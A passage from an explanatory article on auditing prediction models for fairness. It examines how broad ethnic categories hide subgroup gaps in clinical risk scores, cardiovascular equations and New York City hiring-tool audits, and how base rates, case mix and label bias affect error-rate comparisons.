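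The same problem affects the researchers' additional calibration test. They sorted patients into ten bands by predicted risk and averaged the absolute difference between predicted and observed rates. The admission model had an error of 2.5 per cent over all patients, and the other two had errors below 0.3 per cent. In 8 of 12 combinations of outcome and coarse group, at least one granular group had a significantly different error. But the formula counts chance differences in either direction as error, so even a perfectly calibrated admission score would have a measured error of roughly 4 per cent in a group as small as the Korean one.

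Counting every group equally also affects the standard deviation. If the FNR were 10 points higher for Brazilian patients than for the other five White groups, and those five had the same rate, the standard deviation would be 3.7 points unweighted but less than 0.8 points weighted by visits.

A coarse group's AUROC includes mixed pairs, so a granular group's AUROC can differ significantly from it even if the granular groups don't differ from one another. This is less of a concern for Black and White patients, because most of the pairs in those groups come from people who gave only the broad label. Four of the six significant AUROC results are in those two groups, and these four are therefore the study's best evidence of a difference that base rates don't explain.

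The patients came from one emergency department, and Movva and colleagues warn against applying their results for particular groups elsewhere. Some researchers dispute counting Brazilian and Portuguese patients as White. If Brazilian patients were counted as Hispanic instead, the White group would lose a consistent outlier and the Hispanic group would gain one. Movva and colleagues argue that any mapping would hide important gaps, but they report results for only one mapping.

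Even the finest labels are broad. "African", "Southeast Asian" and "Other European" each cover many countries, and the patients who answered only "White" or "Black" may differ among themselves as much as the named groups differ from each other. The results would miss any variation within these groups. This works in the opposite direction from the bias from noise, which could make the study overstate the differences between groups.

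### Heart-risk equations in California

Researchers have also compared groups in other hospitals and on a different outcome, cardiovascular risk. For years, American doctors used the pooled cohort equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. By 2019, researchers had found that these equations overestimated risk by very different amounts across Asian and Hispanic groups. The ratio of predicted to observed events ranged from 1.1 for Puerto Rican patients to 1.9 for Chinese patients. More recently, *Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and genetic ancestry in relation to atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* reported greater overestimation for Hispanic people of Caribbean background than for other Hispanic people.

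The American Heart Association designed its PREVENT equations to improve on this without using race. According to *Are Current Lipid Guidelines Adequate for South Asian Patients?*, the 2026 American cholesterol guideline replaced the older equations with PREVENT, but dedicated validation studies in South Asian populations are still missing. However, two large Californian studies had already reported results for South Asian patients as a subgroup.

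The larger of these is *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 542,848 members of a southern Californian health system for up to ten years. The C index in the table is a version of AUROC for events that happen over time. The ratios are predicted risk divided by observed risk, so a value above 1 means the equation overestimates risk. The full equation adds blood sugar, a urine test for kidney damage and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation to the base equation.

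| | C index, base | Predicted/observed, base | Predicted/observed, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.764 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Asian, all | 0.773 | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.806 | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Filipino | 0.760 | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Japanese | 0.757 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Korean | 0.748 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| South Asian | 0.761 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 0.755 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Vietnamese | 0.738 | 1.23 | 0.97 |
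| Pacific Islander | 0.757 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

The broad Asian category clearly masks differences in the C index. The gap between White and Asian patients is 0.009, while the gap between Chinese and Vietnamese patients is 0.068, and the confidence intervals for Chinese and Vietnamese patients do not overlap. Most of the variation among Asian groups comes from the Chinese group, since the other six have similar values and overlapping intervals. All six have a lower C index than Asian patients as a whole. Pairs of patients from different ethnic groups can raise the pooled figure in this way, and that figure also includes the 24 per cent of Asian patients who did not specify an ethnicity.

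The full equation's errors for Asian subgroups partly cancel out, so the ratio for Asian patients as a whole is 0.96, which looks nearly accurate. The equation underestimates risk by about 16 per cent for South Asian patients and 17 per cent for Southeast Asian patients other than Vietnamese ones. It overestimates risk by 7 per cent for Korean patients, though that could be chance because the interval includes 1. Underestimates could lead doctors to withhold preventive treatment from people who would benefit.

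American data have often combined Asian people with Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. In this study, the base equation overestimated risk by 18 per cent for Asian people and underestimated it by 14 per cent for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Based on the observed numbers of events, merging the groups would have shown an overestimate of about 15 per cent. An auditor would then have wrongly concluded that the equation overestimates risk for Pacific Islanders.

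Even so, calibration differs about as much between broad groups as within them. On the base equation, White and Asian patients differ by 0.34, and the seven Asian groups span 0.35. On the full equation, the gap between White and Asian patients is 0.33, and the Asian groups span 0.24. A standard audit by broad group would have caught the most serious error in the table, the full equation's large underestimate for White patients.

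In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) examined the base version of the equations in 361,778 primary care patients in northern California. They describe the differences among Asian and Hispanic subgroups as small. They assessed calibration with a slope, which is ideally 1 and usually falls below 1 when an equation overestimates risk. For all cardiovascular disease combined, the slope was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, but 0.99 for Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients. The slopes for Hispanic subgroups varied less, from 0.95 to 1.04.

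Yan and colleagues' figures allow a rough repeat of the Boston comparison. The standard deviation of the C index is 0.022 across the Asian, Black, Hispanic and White groups, 0.021 across the Asian subgroups and 0.009 across the Hispanic subgroups. For the calibration slope, the standard deviations are 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04. Variation within the two coarse groups they split is therefore no larger than variation between coarse groups, and for calibration it is clearly smaller. This doesn't contradict the Boston results, which concerned other outcomes and metrics. It does show that auditors can't assume performance varies more within coarse groups than between them, because that depends on the score and the population.

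A comparison in northern California supports the Boston finding that the same features can imply different risks. Filipino and Mexican patients had similar ages, weights, blood pressure, cholesterol and rates of diabetes. PREVENT predicted risk well for Mexican patients but overestimated it for Filipino patients. The two groups must differ in some way the equation leaves out, whether in their health, their circumstances or how their diagnoses are recorded.

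The two Californian studies found that the equations performed worst for different groups. In the southern study, Vietnamese patients had the lowest C index, at 0.738. In the northern study, theirs was 0.83, the same as for Asian patients overall. The confidence intervals for the two Vietnamese estimates do not overlap, but the northern estimate is based on only 69 events. To define the outcome, Yan and colleagues counted diagnoses from outpatient visits, whereas Au and colleagues relied mainly on hospital discharges and deaths. Both studies excluded people with incomplete records. In the northern study, this removed 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible patients, and those who remained may not represent their groups.

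A risk score's error may vary even among patients with the same granular label. PREVENT overestimated the risk of heart attack and stroke for Chinese patients in both parts of California. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* reports that in China, PREVENT underestimated the risk for men and was accurate for women. Migration, diet, health care and record-keeping could all contribute to the difference. If a hospital used the Californian results to correct scores for every patient labelled "Chinese", it might make them less accurate for some recent arrivals.

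There is less evidence from other kinds of clinical model. *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (2023) extends the claim to models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. Ahmed (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*, describes a study of readmission among 112,077 patients after surgery for colorectal cancer. The study's models failed a test of equal treatment only for patients in the "Other" race category, who made up less than 6 per cent of the sample. The broad categories revealed a gap in this case, but the label "Other" does not show who was affected.

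### Broad labels inside the model

Two further studies used ethnic labels as model inputs, so they test something different from an audit, but they are still relevant to what a broad label leaves out. Watson, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *From prediction to practice*, built models to predict kidney and liver problems during chemotherapy at three British hospitals. They trained one version on patients' specific ethnic groups and drug regimens, and another on only broad ethnic categories and the number of drugs in the regimen.

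The detailed and broad versions performed almost identically overall. But the detailed version did better for women and for Indian and Pakistani patients, and the broad version did better for men and older patients. Had the researchers compared only the overall results, they would have seen no reason to prefer either version.

The experiment can't show that finer ethnic labels caused these differences, because the researchers changed the ethnic and treatment categories together. Watson and colleagues suspect that the women's results depended on treatment. All the breast cancer regimens in the study used two drugs, so the broad version didn't distinguish between them. The comparison also used a hospital with 144 patients, of whom 17 developed a kidney problem and 24 a liver problem by the study's definitions. Results for an ethnic subgroup there could depend on one or two people.

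*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) provides a more informative case. Doctors judge a patient's lungs by comparing how much air the patient can breathe out with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Some equations for the expected amount also adjust for race. Shah and colleagues trained models on healthy adults in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on other UK Biobank participants and on people in NHANES, an American health survey.

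Adding race to a model with age, sex and height reduced the average error for Asian participants by 48 per cent in the British data but increased it by 1.8 per cent in the American data. When the model also included sitting height, waist size and immigration status, adding race reduced the British error by 23 per cent but increased the American error by 19 per cent. For Black participants, adding race to the first model reduced the error by 47 per cent in the British data and 30 per cent in the American data.

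The researchers' estimates of average lung capacity may explain why. After adjustment for age and sex, Asian participants breathed out 1,014 millilitres less than White participants in Britain and 867 less in the United States. Height accounted for 39 per cent of the British gap and 60 per cent of the American one, leaving gaps of about 620 and 350 millilitres. A model that learned the British adjustment would therefore subtract roughly 270 millilitres too much for the average Asian American, which is not much smaller than the 350-millilitre error from ignoring race. For Black participants, the remaining gaps were about 720 millilitres in Britain and 650 in the United States, so the British adjustment was close to one based on American data.

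A likely reason for the Asian mismatch is that the label covers different people in each country. In Britain, "Asian" commonly refers to people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi origin, while in the United States it also includes large Chinese, Filipino, Vietnamese and Korean populations. Shah and colleagues name inconsistent racial categories as one possible source of the difference between the datasets, but they did not split the label, so they could not test this. The American sample also had only 89 Asian participants, and the two surveys used different equipment and mostly took place in different decades. Until someone repeats the test with finer labels, an equation's accuracy for "Asian" patients in one country is weak evidence of its accuracy for "Asian" patients in another.

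## When a gap between groups is a fault of the model

Error rates can differ between two groups even when every prediction is as good as it could be, because one group may contain more people at high risk. The gap could also arise because the model misjudges risk in one group, or because the records are less accurate about who in that group had the outcome. An auditor needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. Retraining may help if the model misjudges risk in one group, but it will change very little if the groups differ only in risk. If the records are wrong, a model retrained on them will learn the same errors.

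### Unequal error rates from a calibrated model

Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 10 or 60 per cent, and both figures are exactly right. The hospital flags everyone with a risk above 50 per cent. Groups A and B have 100 patients each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given a risk of 10% | 50 | 90 |
| Of these, had the outcome | 5 | 9 |
| Patients given a risk of 60% | 50 | 10 |
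| Of these, had the outcome | 30 | 6 |
| Base rate | 35% | 15% |
| FNR | 14% | 60% |
| FPR | 31% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| AUPRC | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The model misses 5 of the 35 patients with the outcome in group A and 9 of the 15 in group B, although its risk estimates are correct for everyone. Most people in group B have a low risk, but there are 90 of them, so some still have the outcome. An auditor who compared only the FNRs might conclude that the model flags too few people in group B, while one who compared only the FPRs might conclude that it flags too many in group A.

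Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. If a hospital applies one threshold to everybody, unfair treatment would show up among patients near that threshold, at the margin, but error rates also count patients far from it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows how misleading this can be, using the Florida data on COMPAS, the reoffending score. Police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of White defendants for violent offences. The researchers trained a model on these data that ranked both groups about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but its FPR was much higher for Black defendants. They could equalise the FPRs by discarding information about Black defendants, but only once the AUROC for that group had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

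Tests of human decisions have the same weakness. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that comparing the success rates of decisions across groups can mislead in practice.

### Base rates, case mix and the ranking measures

AUPRC follows the base rate even more directly than the error rates do. At any threshold, precision is

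$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-FNR)}{p\,(1-FNR) + (1-p)\,FPR}$$

where *p* is the base rate. Suppose a model has an FNR of 25 per cent and an FPR of 20 per cent in every group. Its precision is 71 per cent in a group with a base rate of 40 per cent, 48 per cent where the base rate is 20 per cent, and 19 per cent where it is 6 per cent, roughly the share of Boston visits with a critical outcome. The same happens at every other threshold, so the whole precision-recall curve is lower in the group with the lower base rate. Two groups can therefore have identical error rates at every threshold, and identical AUROCs, but very different AUPRCs.

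AUROC doesn't contain the base rate in this way, but it depends on case mix (the range of conditions and risks among the patients). AUROC is higher in group A than in group B because group A's risks vary more. If everyone in another group had a true risk of 35 per cent, that group would have the same base rate as group A, but no model could rank its members by risk, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

### A model that misjudges one group

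Suppose group C has the same true risks as group A, with 50 patients at 10 per cent and 50 at 60 per cent, but the model wrongly gives 25 of the high-risk patients a risk of 10 per cent. It misses 20 of the 35 patients with the outcome, so the FNR is 57 per cent, close to group B's 60 per cent. But of the 75 patients given a risk of 10 per cent, 20 (27 per cent) have the outcome. The calibration check therefore reveals a fault in the model, whereas the high FNR alone could also be due to a low base rate. The positive predictive value would not reveal the fault, since it is 60 per cent in all three groups.

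COMPAS has this kind of fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that more than 60 per cent of men with a score of seven reoffended, compared with less than half of women with that score. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would therefore overestimate the risk for women.

A calibration check can also miss a fault. In another example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, a bank estimates an applicant's risk of default from their postcode alone. If Black and White applicants default equally often within each postcode, the score is calibrated for both groups. The bank could still use it to refuse nearly all Black applicants in areas with high default rates, including those whose income and credit history would qualify them for a loan. Similarly, a model that gave everyone in group A a risk of 35 per cent would be calibrated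 on average, but it would flag nobody.

In medicine, a model may lack useful information about a group because its members see doctors less often. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the health records of 134,513 participants in All of Us, a large American health study, with the conditions they reported themselves. For 78 per cent of the conditions, the records were less reliable for people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Adding the self-reported conditions to the model's inputs raised its sensitivity (1 − FNR) for people with poorer access by 11.2 percentage points. Part of the original gap therefore came from missing information that a hospital could collect, rather than from a fixed difference in risk.

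### Four ways in which groups differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams of how a group's features and outcomes arise to work out which measures should be equal across groups if the model is optimal. An optimal model returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs. The table gives their results for four simple kinds of difference between groups.

| Kind of difference | What differs between groups | Does the same score mean the same risk? | Are FNR and FPR equal? |
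|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The features, but not the risk they imply | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The risk that the same features imply | Only if the model uses the group label | No |
| Label shift | The base rate, but not what people with or without the outcome look like | Only if the model uses the group label | Only if the model does not use it |
| Presentation shift | What people with or without the outcome look like, but not the base rate | Only if the model uses the group label | No |

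"No" here means that an optimal model doesn't guarantee equality, though the figures could match by chance. If one group were older, for example, but people of the same age had the same risk in both groups, the difference would be covariate shift. Outcome shift would arise if two groups had the same test results but one had less access to treatment. If an infection were more common in one group but caused the same symptoms in both, that would be label shift. Presentation shift would arise if the infection were equally common in both groups but caused different symptoms. Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once.

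Under label shift, a model with misleading scores can pass a test of equal error rates that a model with accurate scores fails. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, half of one group and a tenth of the other had the outcome. Their settings imply that, at a threshold of 50 per cent, an optimal model without the group label has an FNR of 28 per cent and an FPR of 8 per cent in both groups. Yet a score of 50 per cent would correspond to a true risk of 70 per cent in the first group and 21 per cent in the second. If the model used the group label, its scores would be accurate in both groups, but the FNRs would be 16 per cent in the first and 54 per cent in the second.

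Whether an auditor should expect label shift depends partly on what the model predicts. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, distinguishes prognosis from diagnosis. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If only the mix of patients changes, its calibration should stay the same while its AUROC changes. A diagnostic model usually infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, so in that case its AUROC should stay the same while its calibration changes.

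Van Amsterdam tested this on 1,170 validation studies of 342 heart-disease models and found that AUROC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The comparison is weak because only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models. The theory is about changes between clinical settings, but the same reasoning applies to demographic groups if they differ only in case mix.

The distinction matters when a measure is said to be independent of the base rate. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tests a model for detecting enlarged hearts on groups identified by an algorithm rather than on demographic groups. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the groups, and the paper concludes that base rates alone cannot explain the gaps. That conclusion is sound if an enlarged heart looks much the same in every group. But if some groups contain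 mostly borderline cases, sensitivity could be lower in those groups without any fault in the model. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89, but only one group's AUROC differed significantly from that of everyone outside the group.

### Comparing groups with the same mix

An auditor can try to remove the effect of case mix before judging the model. Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to have the same mix as a group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. The auditor can match on the features, the outcome or the model's score.

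Suppose everyone in a large population has an accurate score of either 10 or 60 per cent. If we reweight the population to match group B, 90 per cent of people have the lower score and the false negative rate (FNR) is 60 per cent, the same as group B's. The mix of scores therefore explains group B's whole gap. If we reweight the population to match group C, 75 per cent have the lower score and the FNR is 33 per cent. Group C's actual FNR is 57 per cent, so the mix of scores leaves 24 percentage points unexplained.

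Pfohl and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, training each model on 50,000 cases and evaluating it on 20,000. The results generally agreed with the theory. They then used Californian census survey data from 2013 to 2018 to predict who earned more than $50,000 and who had public health insurance. The share of people earning more than $50,000 ranged from 20 per cent among Hispanic people to 50 per cent among White people. The share with public health insurance ranged from 29 per cent among Asian people to 51 per cent among Black people.

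In the income model, matching on the features explained much of the difference in performance between groups, and adding race improved performance only slightly. In the insurance model, differences remained for most groups after matching, and adding race helped nearly all of them. Without race, the same score from the insurance model also corresponded to a different risk in nearly every group, though the miscalibration looked small. So gaps between the same racial groups can have different causes in two models built from the same survey.

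The income model's scores were also miscalibrated for "Other", a category that combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. This group made up less than 1 per cent of the sample. Adding race to the shared model did not solve the problem, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have had too few examples of this group. They did not split the category, so we can't tell from the results whether the separate model worked equally well for everyone in it.

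Matching can hide a model's faults. Suppose a model predicts poorly for old people in every group, and one group is older than the rest. Once the auditor matches on age, the gap disappears, even though the model is at fault and the older group is harmed most. Matching on the score can also miss faults, as calibration can, because a score that ignores useful information can pass either check.

Selection bias is harder to deal with, since it affects the test data as well as the training data. In one of the simulations, people without the outcome have an 80 per cent chance of entering the dataset, while people with it have a 50 per cent chance in one group and a 25 per cent chance in the other. An optimal model trained on these data would give people with a true risk of 50 per cent a score of about 38 per cent in the first group and 24 per cent in the second. Both scores would look accurate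 on a test set collected in the same way. Without outside knowledge of who is missing, an auditor could not detect the error with either an ordinary audit or a weighted one.

### Errors in the recorded outcome

Every measure so far assumes that the records correctly show who had the outcome. If the records contain errors that differ by group, the data have label bias. For example, police may arrest Black people more often than White people who commit the same minor offence. A model that predicts arrests would then overestimate Black defendants' risk of offending, and an audit that used arrests as the outcome would not detect the error.

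Researchers disagree about whether such gaps in chest X-ray models are the models' fault. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported that models misclassified sick patients as healthy more often in underserved groups. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the data could not support this conclusion, because differences in age and base rate would produce unequal error rates at a single threshold. In one of the datasets, doctors had found nothing wrong in 7 to 9 per cent of women over 40, depending on race, but in 14 to 21 per cent of younger women.

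Their more serious objection is that the test labels can be biased. Suppose 100 patients in an underserved group are ill, but doctors recognise the disease in only 80. A perfect model flags all 100, and the audit counts 20 of them as false alarms. A model that has learned to copy the doctors flags 80 and appears to make no mistakes, although it misses 20 sick people. Biased labels can thus make a fair model look unfair, or vice versa. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the best remedy, and perhaps the only one, is for experts to relabel the images.

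Doctors can also create label bias through the tests they order. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examined MIMIC-IV, a companion database from the same Boston hospital as the emergency records, and found that Black patients were significantly less likely than White patients to receive several common tests. If researchers count untested patients as healthy, more disease will go unrecorded in the group that doctors test less.

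### What this implies for the Boston results

At least part of the spread in AUPRC, FPR and FNR in the Boston study may not be a fault of the model, because all three followed the base rates of the granular groups. The admission results for Brazilian patients, for example, have the same pattern as group B's. Base rates don't explain the significant differences in AUROC, but case mix could. All three outcomes in the study were future events, and van Amsterdam's theory predicts that AUROC for such events will change with the mix of patients.

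The same features implied different risks in different granular groups, which is better evidence of a fault. This suggests outcome shift, in which case a model without granular labels cannot generally be calibrated in every group. One of these features was blood oxygen, whose relationship with critical outcomes differed among the granular groups within both the Black and Hispanic categories. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) notes that pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, overestimated it in minority patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Uneven measurement error could therefore be one cause of these differences, but Movva and colleagues did not test this.

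Calibration would be the most direct evidence, but chance inflates the Boston study's measure of calibration error in small groups. A simpler check would be the average difference between observed outcomes and predicted risks in each group, which *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses. Chance errors in opposite directions partly cancel in this average. With 774 Korean visits, it could detect an admission score that was too high or too low by more than roughly 3.5 percentage points on average, but it would miss a score that was too high for some Korean patients and too low for others. The Californian heart-risk studies compare predicted risk with observed risk, so the differences they found between Asian subgroups are stronger evidence of a fault than the Boston error rates.

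Label bias complicates even this evidence, because hospital admission is a clinician's decision and may depend on insurance, language or the number of free beds as well as illness. If doctors admitted Brazilian patients less readily than equally sick patients from other groups, some of the model's false alarms would be patients who should have been admitted. Transfer to intensive care is also partly a clinician's decision, though death is not. Patients may return to a different hospital, and a database from one hospital would not record those visits. A panel of doctors could review a sample of cases from each granular group, without seeing the patient's race, and judge who needed admission.

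### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the people with the outcome did the model miss? | FNR | Base rate, case mix and threshold |
| What share of the people without it did the model flag? | FPR | Base rate, case mix and threshold |
| How often is a flag correct? | Positive predictive value, or AUPRC across all thresholds | Base rate |
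| Does the score rank people within the group well? | AUROC | How much risk varies in the group |
| Does the same score mean the same risk in each group? | Calibration by group | Errors in the recorded outcome |
| Would other people with the same mix have the same error rate? | Weighted comparison | Selection bias and the choice of what to match |

A group's calibration can reveal a fault in the model, but a high FNR means real harm to patients whatever the cause. In group B, the model doesn't flag 9 of the 15 patients who need a bed, and the accuracy of their scores doesn't help them. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues stress that a sick patient whom a model labels healthy may go without treatment. According to the magazine The Pathologist, they accepted several criticisms of their X-ray study, including the one about base rates, but maintained that developers must address the biases before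 anyone uses such models in clinics.

This is a good reason to report unequal miss rates, but it does not settle how to respond to them. A hospital could catch the other nine patients in group B by flagging everyone with a 10 per cent risk, but this would also produce 81 more false alarms. If that trade-off is worthwhile, it is equally worthwhile for patients in group A with the same risk, and the hospital should lower the threshold for both groups. This argument assumes that errors do equal harm in each group and that the recorded outcomes are sound. If a missed illness does more harm in group B, for instance because its members find it harder to return to hospital, a lower threshold for that group could be justified.

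The hospital could also equalise the FNRs by missing 16 more patients in group A, but this would help nobody. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* calls this levelling down and argues that fairness measures should aim to improve results for the worse-served group. Improving results for a group like B would require new information to separate the nine patients who need a bed from the 81 who don't. For a group like C, the hospital could correct the scores or retrain the model. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive care, found that carefully choosing additional training data and then recalibrating the model generally improved subgroup performance more than either step alone.

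## The categories used in audits of hiring, medical, face and speech systems

The clinical finding applies to other AI systems only if their audits also use broad groups and performance varies within those groups. The first condition is easy to check because laws and technical reports list the categories, but the second is harder because measuring variation within a group requires finer labels.

### Hiring audits in New York City

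New York City has unusually detailed rules for hiring audits. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or screens people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

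Auditors must use the categories on the EEO-1, a form on which larger American employers report their workers' race and sex to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The auditors give results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. Korean and Indian applicants both count as "Asian".

The law's basic measure is the selection rate, the share of applicants in a category whom the software moves forward. Dividing it by the rate of the most selected category gives the impact ratio. *The Rules of the City of New York* include this worked example:

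| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45.1% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 43.9% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 43.7% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

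The software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6 per cent. Dividing that rate by 51.7 per cent gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. The rule is a rule of thumb rather than the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

A selection rate for a broad group is a weighted average, so it can hide a gap in the same way as a false negative rate. Suppose 100 of the 616 Asian applicants are Vietnamese and the software selects 30 of them. The other 516 Asian applicants become the most selected group, with 272 selected, or 52.7 per cent. The impact ratio for Vietnamese applicants is 0.57, far below the four-fifths threshold, although the published ratio for all Asian applicants is 0.95.

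The city's own example contains a smaller gap of this kind. The software selects 52 per cent of Asian men and 46 per cent of Asian women, a gap more than twice as large as the one between White and Asian applicants. Readers can see it because the law requires auditors to split each race by sex, though it doesn't require them to split a race by national origin.

Anyone reading a published audit can also use the averaging rule to check for mistakes, and the example contains one. The table of combined categories gives selection rates of 43.9 per cent for Hispanic men and 43.2 per cent for Hispanic women, so the rate for all Hispanic applicants can't be 50 per cent, as the table by race has it. The table by race has 13 more Hispanic applicants than the combined table but 32 more Hispanic people selected, so the extra applicants can't explain the difference. With the combined table's figures,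 the Hispanic impact ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

Unlike the Boston study, these audits measure selection rates rather than accuracy. Local Law 144 doesn't require auditors to know who would have done the job well, and without that information they can't calculate a false negative rate or check calibration. A low selection rate for Vietnamese applicants could mean that the software misjudges them, or that fewer of them had the experience the employer wanted. Hiring audits use groups as coarse as those in the clinic, so they can hide gaps in selection, but those gaps may not reflect gaps in accuracy.

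For software that produces a score, auditors instead report the share of each category that scores above the median for all applicants. An employer who interviews only the top tenth uses a much higher cut-off. Two granular groups could have equal shares above the median but very unequal shares in the top tenth, and reporting results for smaller groups at the median wouldn't reveal that gap.

### Small categories and unknown applicants

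An auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and selection rate. In the city's example, Native American applicants fall below this limit, as do Native American women in the combined table, who have the only impact ratio below 0.8. The software selected 7 of these 17 women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

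There is good statistical reason to distrust a ratio based on 17 people, but if the law ever required granular categories, the same exemption would cover many of them. The city's example would include 26 Korean applicants, or 1 per cent of the total, if they made up the same share of Asian applicants as Korean patients did of Asian visits in Boston, about 4 per cent.

Auditors must also state how many people they left out whose sex or race was unknown (250 in the example). The enforcement agency doesn't allow auditors to infer race from other information, so an employer has less data when applicants skip the question.

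Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much these missing people could matter. If *n* applicants in a category have known labels, the software selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants have no label, the category's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The lower limit is the rate if all the unlabelled applicants belong to this category and the software rejected every one. For Black applicants in the city's example, the lower limit is 170/640, or 26.6 per cent, and the upper limit is 420/640, or 65.6 per cent. If the White rate stays at 51.7 per cent, the impact ratio could be from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the published 0.84.

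It is very unlikely that all 250 people are Black. If the unlabelled applicants have the same racial mix as everyone else, about 38 of them are Black, but the lower limit for the impact ratio is still only 0.77. The limits are almost useless for a granular group. If the software selected 13 of the 26 Korean applicants, their true selection rate could be anything from 5 to 95 per cent, because the unlabelled applicants far outnumber the group.

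### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit that employers, software vendors and auditors had published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together.

Part of that difference is arithmetic. The city's format has two sexes, seven racial categories and fourteen combinations of the two, and the lowest of fourteen rates tends to be further from the highest than the lower of two. This result is also consistent with an earlier one, because each audit contains many ratios. Wright and colleagues, whom Gerchick and colleagues cite, examined 13 audit reports and found that 96 per cent of 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. A complete audit contains 23 ratios. If each had an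 independent 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 61 per cent of audits would include at least one that did.

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the labelled ones. Where the audits disclosed how many labels were missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each impact ratio. In 70 per cent of cases, the lower limit was below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. That assumes all the unlabelled applicants belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. When they distributed the unlabelled applicants in proportion to the labelled ones, 28 per cent of the ratios could still fall below 0.8. This uncertainty already affects the broad categories, before any analysis of more granular groups.

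Some of the audits contain little information about real applicants. Sixteen per cent of the reports used "test data", which the law permits when an employer has too few records. In some cases the auditors generated applicants' scores at random, and in others every group in the data had the same selection rate. A tool would look equally fair on such data no matter how finely the auditor divided the applicants.

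Many of the 75 per cent of reports that used real records may combine data from several employers and types of job, as the law allows. This pooling can also hide gaps. Software might select Asian applicants at a high rate for warehouse jobs and a low rate for management jobs, and an audit that merged the two would report a rate in between. Reports that JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies posted about tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to include results from the same analysis, so readers could not tell how the tools performed for any one company.

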